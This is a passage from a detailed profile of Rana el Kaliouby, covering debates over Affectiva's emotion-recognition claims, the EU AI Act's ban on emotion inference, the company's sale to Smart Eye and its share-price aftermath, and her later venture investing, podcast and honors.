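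El Kaliouby had accepted since her thesis that context matters. When asked on the Brainfluence podcast how reliable faces are, she said that there are tens or perhaps hundreds of kinds of smile, and that a smile's meaning depends on its timing, its intensity and what else the face and voice are doing. She thereby conceded much of the objection, though she did not mention Barrett.

Her more practical answer was to compare viewers with others from the same country, so Affectiva judged a Japanese viewer against other Japanese viewers. The company had found that women smiled 40% more than men in the United States, 25% more in France and Germany, and no more in Britain. Viewers in China showed almost no expression while a moderator was present, but were as expressive as Americans once the company changed the setting. Comparing within countries is sensible, and it may be enough for advertisements,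 since the differences between individuals partly cancel out over hundreds of viewers. It is much less useful for interpreting one person's face. The podcast's host, Roger Dooley, had once watched a funny cartoon with Affectiva's online tool and got an almost flat line, and a national average could not show whether he was bored or quietly amused.

El Kaliouby also told Fake that 93% of communication is nonverbal, and that a text message therefore loses nearly everything. The figure comes from the psychologist Albert Mehrabian's 1960s experiments on how people judge a speaker's feelings when words, tone and face conflict. He never meant it to apply to communication in general.

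How universal facial expressions are is still controversial and under study, according to Lyons. But Affectiva was selling emotion scores, so it was up to the company to show that the scores were right, and good results in detecting smiles and eyebrow movements don't show that.

### Surveillance capitalism

Shoshana Zuboff's objection doesn't depend on whether the scores are accurate. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, describes an economy in which companies collect data about people's behavior to predict and influence it for profit. She presents Affectiva as a case in which good intentions gave way to that market and a tool for autistic people ended up serving advertisers.

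This is a bit unfair as a description of how Affectiva got its data, because Zuboff's main examples are companies that take data from people who barely notice, and Affectiva's viewers had agreed to be recorded. But it is close to what Picard told Khatchadourian about where the company ended up. The viewers' consent also covers only themselves, and advertisers use their reactions to influence millions of other people who haven't consented.

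Fake raised a similar worry with el Kaliouby, without naming Zuboff. Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, had suggested on the program that advertising with this kind of feedback could make people want things they would rather not want. El Kaliouby agreed that someone could use the technology to manipulate shoppers or voters, and said that political advertising worried her most. An autocrat might punish people for smirking at his speech. But she argued that "we're already in this world", since companies already use personal data to target advertisements. That is true, but it is a weak defense for a company that helps them do it better. Her stronger point was that any technology can be used well or badly, and that a company can choose its customers. Ito answered that once people know something can be done, someone else will do it.

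### What European law now forbids

The European Union has since taken part of that choice away from companies. Since February 2, 2025, its AI Act has prohibited systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to job applicants too, so it covers the kind of video interviews el Kaliouby defended in 2020 if the software infers emotions from the applicant's face. It very probably also covers one of the uses that excited her most, an online course that adapts when a student looks confused or bored. Her rule was to get people's consent, but the ban applies even when they give it.

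The law still permits most of Affectiva's business, including testing advertisements on volunteers. However, the Act classes emotion recognition outside the banned settings as high-risk, which brings extra duties. Its preamble does not count tiredness as an emotion, so a car may still warn a sleepy driver. Under the preamble, detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile or a frown, counts as emotion recognition only if it is used to infer what someone feels.

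## What did the sale to Smart Eye bring, and what has she done since?

Smart Eye, a Swedish maker of eye-tracking software for cars, agreed to buy Affectiva on May 25, 2021, and completed the purchase that June. It paid mostly in its own shares, which had lost about four fifths of their value by the end of 2022. El Kaliouby stayed on as deputy chief executive until about the spring of 2024. She now invests in AI start-ups.

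### The price

Smart Eye bought Affectiva for $73.5 million. According to its stock exchange announcement, it paid $6 million in cash, about 8% of the price, and the rest in 2,354,668 new shares, worth $67.5 million at the time. The price was about 14.7 times Affectiva's annual revenue, which was about $5 million in the year to March 2021.

That is a lot for a twelve-year-old company with about 100 employees. Revenue was roughly $50,000 per employee, so Affectiva was almost certainly losing money, even with a gross margin of 86%. In the joint announcement, Smart Eye (2021) and Affectiva said that 28% of the Fortune Global 500, or 140 companies, used Affectiva's software to test advertisements and programs. Even if all of Affectiva's revenue had come from those 140 companies, they would have paid an average of only about $36,000 a year each.

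The result was modest for Affectiva's investors. They had put in between $50 million and $60 million, so the sale price was 1.2 to 1.5 times what they had invested, and some had waited nine years or more. Venture investors usually have first claim on the proceeds of a sale. If Affectiva's did, the founders and staff may have received fairly little.

### What happened to the shares

The announcement fixed the number of shares, which Smart Eye priced at 238.50 Swedish kronor (SEK) each, the average over the previous ten trading days. Sellers who kept their shares would gain if the price later rose and lose if it fell.

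Smart Eye's share price fell substantially. The table combines year-end prices from the company's annual report for 2023 (Smart Eye, 2024) with two recent prices, one for May 2026 from Stock Analysis' *Smart Eye AB Earnings Call Transcripts* page and one for November from Börsdata, a Swedish financial data service.

| Date | Share price (SEK) | Change from the deal price |
|---|---|---|
| Deal, May 2021 | 238.50 | |
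| End of 2021 | 196.60 | −18% |
| End of 2022 | 45.86 | −81% |
| End of 2023 | 88.80 | −56% |
| May 26, 2026 | 89.35 | −56% |
| November 9, 2026 | 47.40 | −77% |

The last three percentages are adjusted for a share offer in February 2023, when Smart Eye needed money and raised about SEK 325 million by offering its shareholders new shares at SEK 25.50, about 58% of the market price. Discounted new shares lower the price of existing ones, but shareholders get something in return because they can buy at the discount or sell the right to do so. Smart Eye uses a factor of 1.18 to make figures from before and after the offer comparable, and the table uses the same factor.

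On this basis, $67.5 million of shares would have been worth about $16 million by November 2026, at the exchange rate of the deal. Few sellers are likely to have lost that much, because most of them didn't have to keep their shares. Smart Eye issued 2,015,626 of the shares at closing, and its announcement listed lock-ups for its own founders, directors and finance and technology chiefs but none for Affectiva's owners. The share price peaked at SEK 285 in June 2021, the month the deal closed, and its low that year was SEK 173. Anyone who sold before the end of 2021 would have received at least 73% of the agreed value.

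The Affectiva shareholders who had to wait for their shares did worse. Smart Eye held back 339,042 shares for 11 of Affectiva's shareholders, seven of them key employees, and promised 84,301 after one year and 254,741 after two. Its share count rose by 84,301 in 2022, and the rise in 2023 is consistent with the second batch. That batch was worth about SEK 61 million at the deal price, but at most SEK 24 million when it arrived, because the share price never rose above SEK 94 in 2023. Such arrangements are common because they give key people a reason to stay, but this one also left those people with more of the risk. A separate program gave Affectiva's staff warrants to buy shares at SEK 218.75 in late 2024, which would have been worth using only if the share price had more than doubled within a year.

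Smart Eye did not name the 11 shareholders or say how much each seller received, so outsiders cannot work out what el Kaliouby earned from the sale. Smart Eye (2023) listed her as owning 31,789 shares in April 2023. Those shares would have been worth about $900,000 at the deal price, but she may have sold other shares by then.

### Why the companies merged

Smart Eye sold driver monitoring, while Affectiva had been moving toward interior sensing, which also covers passengers and the rest of the cabin. Both companies said they agreed to the sale mainly because they expected the driver monitoring market to grow into interior sensing and preferred to enter that market together "rather than continuing as competitors".

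Smart Eye brought to the merger 84 production contracts and a customer list that included 12 of the world's 20 largest carmakers. Affectiva brought software that Smart Eye lacked for recognizing expressions and activities, and the labeled videos to train it. Martin Krantz, Smart Eye's founder and chief executive, presented the deal mainly as a way to improve road safety, while el Kaliouby stressed getting Affectiva's technology to market at scale. Smart Eye also wanted Affectiva's offices in Boston and Cairo and its advertising business. According to Financial IT's *Smart Eye Completes Acquisition of Affectiva* (2021), the merged company's immediate aim was to bid for the interior-sensing contracts that carmakers were starting to offer.

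The plan made sense, but the money was slow to come. Carmakers pay Smart Eye a license fee for each vehicle they build, and they may not start building a model until two or three years after choosing the software. Two truck models that Smart Eye (2025) announced as new business in December 2025 will go into production in early 2028. In 2023, two years after the merger, cars brought in only SEK 74 million of the group's SEK 302 million in sales. Most of the rest came from behavioral research, including iMotions, a Danish company that Smart Eye had also bought in 2021. In April 2024, Smart Eye's auditor, Deloitte, warned of significant doubt that the company could stay in business unless the expected cash arrived.

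Smart Eye survived, and by December 2025 carmakers and truck makers had chosen its software for 368 models. The company estimated the lifetime value of these orders at more than SEK 8.7 billion. Its *Interim Report Q3 January* (2026), published on November 17, 2026, announced a positive operating result, thanks to growth in license fees. Investors have so far been much less enthusiastic than the orders might suggest.

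It is hard to tell how much of this Affectiva contributed, because most of the orders Smart Eye announces are for driver monitoring, which it sold before the merger. Smart Eye has won at least one interior-sensing contract, with a European premium carmaker. It still uses Affectiva's name in its advertising business, where the two companies combined their software to measure whether viewers are paying attention. The Cairo office also did well. Smart Eye had an average of 67 employees in Egypt in 2023, compared with 43 in the United States.

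### Deputy chief executive

El Kaliouby described her new job as scaling up the company and promoting emotion AI in cars, advertising research and elsewhere. In July 2021 she gave the Associated Press an interview, which MarketBeat reprinted as *Smart Eye deputy CEO Rana el Kaliouby talks automotive AI* (2021). Asked to imagine a family trip ten years later, she described a car that detects the children fighting and their mother getting distracted, and starts a game for the back seat. It dims the lights when the children fall asleep, chats with the mother when she gets drowsy, and texts her if she leaves the baby behind. El Kaliouby said she was making this up on the fly.

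She was more careful about what the software could already do. To detect panic, she wanted to combine facial expressions with heart rate and breathing, measured by an optical sensor, and to compare each person's readings with their usual ones. She said this was "not at all ready for prime time". It would still be better than reading emotions from the face alone, because a personal baseline accounts for some individual differences that a national average misses.

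Her answer on privacy departed from Affectiva's old rule of consent, because she now accepted that safety can sometimes override it. She said that a car would process the video immediately and record nothing, and that drivers could probably turn off some features. But a partly self-driving car has to detect whether the driver is ready to take over, and for that "you may not be allowed to turn it off". This exception is reasonable, because a driver who falls asleep endangers other people, while someone who refuses to be filmed watching an advertisement does not.

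Affectiva had refused security work, yet Smart Eye's customer list in 2021 included the US Air Force and Lockheed Martin. Eye tracking has many uses in aviation research unrelated to surveillance, so the sale didn't necessarily break Affectiva's rule, but it did mean that el Kaliouby no longer had the final say. Smart Eye acknowledged in its 2023 report that someone could use its software for "profiling or manipulating people". It said that it checks its business against international embargoes, which rule out certain countries rather than the kinds of use that Affectiva's policy had ruled out.

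She probably left her post as Smart Eye's deputy chief executive in spring 2024, though the company gave her departure little publicity. She still held the post in Smart Eye's *Driving Innovation* (2024), a recorded conversation with Krantz published on March 22, but was no longer on the management team in the company's annual report, which the auditor signed on April 17. The Org's undated *Rana El Kaliouby* page lists a later role as an AI advisor to Smart Eye.

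### Investing in start-ups

El Kaliouby began investing before she left Smart Eye. According to her Constellation Research profile, *Rana el Kaliouby*, she co-founded AI Operators Fund in 2021, and it has invested in 40 very young companies.

El Kaliouby's main firm now is Blue Tulip Ventures, which she co-founded with Gabi Zijderveld. Zijderveld joined Affectiva in 2014 and was chief marketing officer there and then at Smart Eye. She was also on Smart Eye's management team in the April 2023 report but not in the April 2024 report. The Boston Globe listed el Kaliouby under Blue Tulip in its 2024 ranking of local technology leaders, so the firm was active by then. The founders' public profiles do not give the size of its fund.

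Blue Tulip invests at the pre-seed and seed stages, when a company may have little more than a prototype. In Dakota Research Podcast's *Dakota Research Interview*, el Kaliouby said she looks for technology that is hard to copy, data that competitors don't have, and a practical use. The program named Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots, and Synthpop, which automates administrative work in health care, as two of the firm's successes.

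She has several other roles in the industry, though her profiles disagree on some of the titles. XPRIZE's *Dr. Rana el Kaliouby*, which dates from September 2024 or later because it mentions her podcast, lists her as a general partner at AI Operators Fund and a venture partner at BOLD Capital. The Org lists her as a venture partner at AI Operators Fund, an executive fellow at BOLD Capital, and AI partner at BY Venture Partners. It also lists her on the board of Videra Health, which she had joined by April 2023. While at Smart Eye, she was also personally invested in a fund run by the Boston firm Underscore VC, according to the firm's *Rana el Kaliouby* page.

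### What does "human-centric AI" exclude?

El Kaliouby defines human-centric AI as AI that is ethical and good for people and the planet. She has also called it "wholesome AI" and names health, productivity, and food, climate and energy as its main fields. The definition is weak because hardly any founder would admit that their company doesn't meet it.

Her two best-known investments illustrate the problem. Synthpop fits the label well enough, since few people enjoy medical paperwork and delays can harm patients. A humanoid robot is a harder case because it could spare people dangerous or exhausting work but also take away their wages. It could be good for some people and bad for others, and the definition gives no way to weigh those effects.

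Affectiva's rules were much more specific. The label would mean more if Blue Tulip had a similar list of excluded uses, or if there were an example of a promising start-up that she rejected on ethical grounds. Her public profiles contain neither. They describe the fields she likes and the qualities she hopes for, so she probably chooses start-ups mainly on commercial criteria.

One of those criteria, having data that no competitor has, deserves more ethical attention than it gets. Investors like such data, but it is often exclusive because it is private, as medical records and videos of faces are. El Kaliouby knows this better than most investors because she spent a decade collecting recordings of people who had agreed to it. She could require start-ups to get the same kind of consent for their data before she invests, which would exclude some companies.

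The "human-centric" label may still attract founders who share her concerns, and an investor who asks about bias early can get a product changed while that is still easy. But outsiders can't easily see these effects, and so far the label is better evidence of her intentions than of what she would refuse to fund.

### Podcast and teaching

In September 2024 she launched the podcast *Pioneers of AI* with Masters of Scale, a business podcast company. She had co-hosted a PBS Nova series on AI in 2018. Her page on the Masters of Scale site, *Dr. Rana el Kaliouby*, features seven episodes. Four of the guests run or fund technology companies, among them Wade Foster of the automation firm Zapier and the investor Rudina Seseri. The other three are Sherry Turkle, an MIT professor who studies people's relationships with machines, the journalist Ina Fried and the futurist Amy Webb.

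The program's mix of topics is broader than one might expect from an investor. One episode title refers to "a trillion dollar opportunity" and another to the "slippery slope of artificial intimacy". Still, she makes her living from the industry she covers, and a guest may be a potential partner or a competitor of a company she partly owns. The program is therefore better treated as well-informed conversation than as independent reporting.

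She is also an executive fellow at Harvard Business School, a position she has held since at least April 2023 and still held after the podcast began. Executive fellows are practitioners who contribute to teaching, not professors. According to AutoSens' *Rana el Kaliouby* profile, she teaches about AI and start-ups.

### Her recent views

For years, el Kaliouby has said she wants to "humanize technology before it dehumanizes us", but her more specific concerns have shifted somewhat, especially about diversity.

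In 2020 she treated diversity mainly as a way to make AI work properly. The World Economic Forum's *Here's why AI needs a more diverse workforce*, which she co-wrote that year, argued that more varied teams would build less biased systems. She repeated this in the 2021 interview, adding that a good overall score can hide poor results for particular groups. More recently she has talked about who gets rich, and in March 2026 TechCrunch reported her warning that AI's "boys' club" could widen the wealth gap for women. In her Constellation Research profile, she says that companies founded only by women received 2% of venture funding in 2023 and that women make up 11% of American venture capitalists.

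The newer argument is in some ways stronger, because owning shares affects who makes money more directly than a team's makeup affects its product. The makeup of a team does matter, but a mostly male team can test its software on women and fix the problems it finds. If AI companies become very valuable and women own little of them, the gap will widen even if every product is fair. Investors like her stand to benefit from this argument, though that doesn't make it wrong.

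She is torn about AI companions. She told Nanos (2024), in *From helping people on the autism spectrum to improving driver safety*, that a personal assistant could be "a coach, or a friend, or a therapist", but she worried that it would "take away from human-to-human relationships". In the fall of 2025, she spoke on stage at a conference with Scott Kirsner of the business publication InnoLead. Their topics, according to Kirsner (2025) in *Is AI a Bubble… or a Massive Opportunity?*, included the film *Her*, in which a lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system. Her ambivalence is understandable, because she spent twenty years arguing that computers should notice how people feel, and people get attached more easily to computers that do.

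Her advice to founders is more conventional. In the Dakota interview, she told them to stay lean, build something that others can't easily copy and concentrate on real value.

### Awards and lists

Profiles of el Kaliouby tend to list all her honors together, though they differ considerably in importance. The table separates prizes and fellowships from rankings.

| Year | Honor | Given by | Kind |
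|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Innovators Under 35 | MIT Technology Review | Award |
| 2015 | American Ingenuity Award | Smithsonian magazine | Award |
| 2018 | America's Top 50 Women in Tech | Forbes | Media list |
| 2022 | 100 Women of Influence | Entrepreneur | Media list |
| 2023 | Eisenhower Fellowship | Eisenhower Fellowships | Fellowship |
| 2023 | Tech Power Players 50 (No. 33) | The Boston Globe | Media list |

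The first two honors matter most because they recognized her work on software that reads facial expressions. Both come from magazines, but MIT Technology Review uses outside judges to help choose its young innovators. She received both before she became chief executive, so they were not simply rewards for running a company.

The Eisenhower Fellowship supported her study of AI investment around the world. The Boston Globe attributed her 2023 ranking to her work on "equitable, human-centered applications" of AI, which is close to her own description of it. Fortune also put her on its 40 Under 40 list, no later than 2018, when she turned 40. The World Economic Forum has named her a Young Global Leader. AI Magazine's *Lifetime of Achievement* (2023) is a profile published when she was about 45, not a career award.
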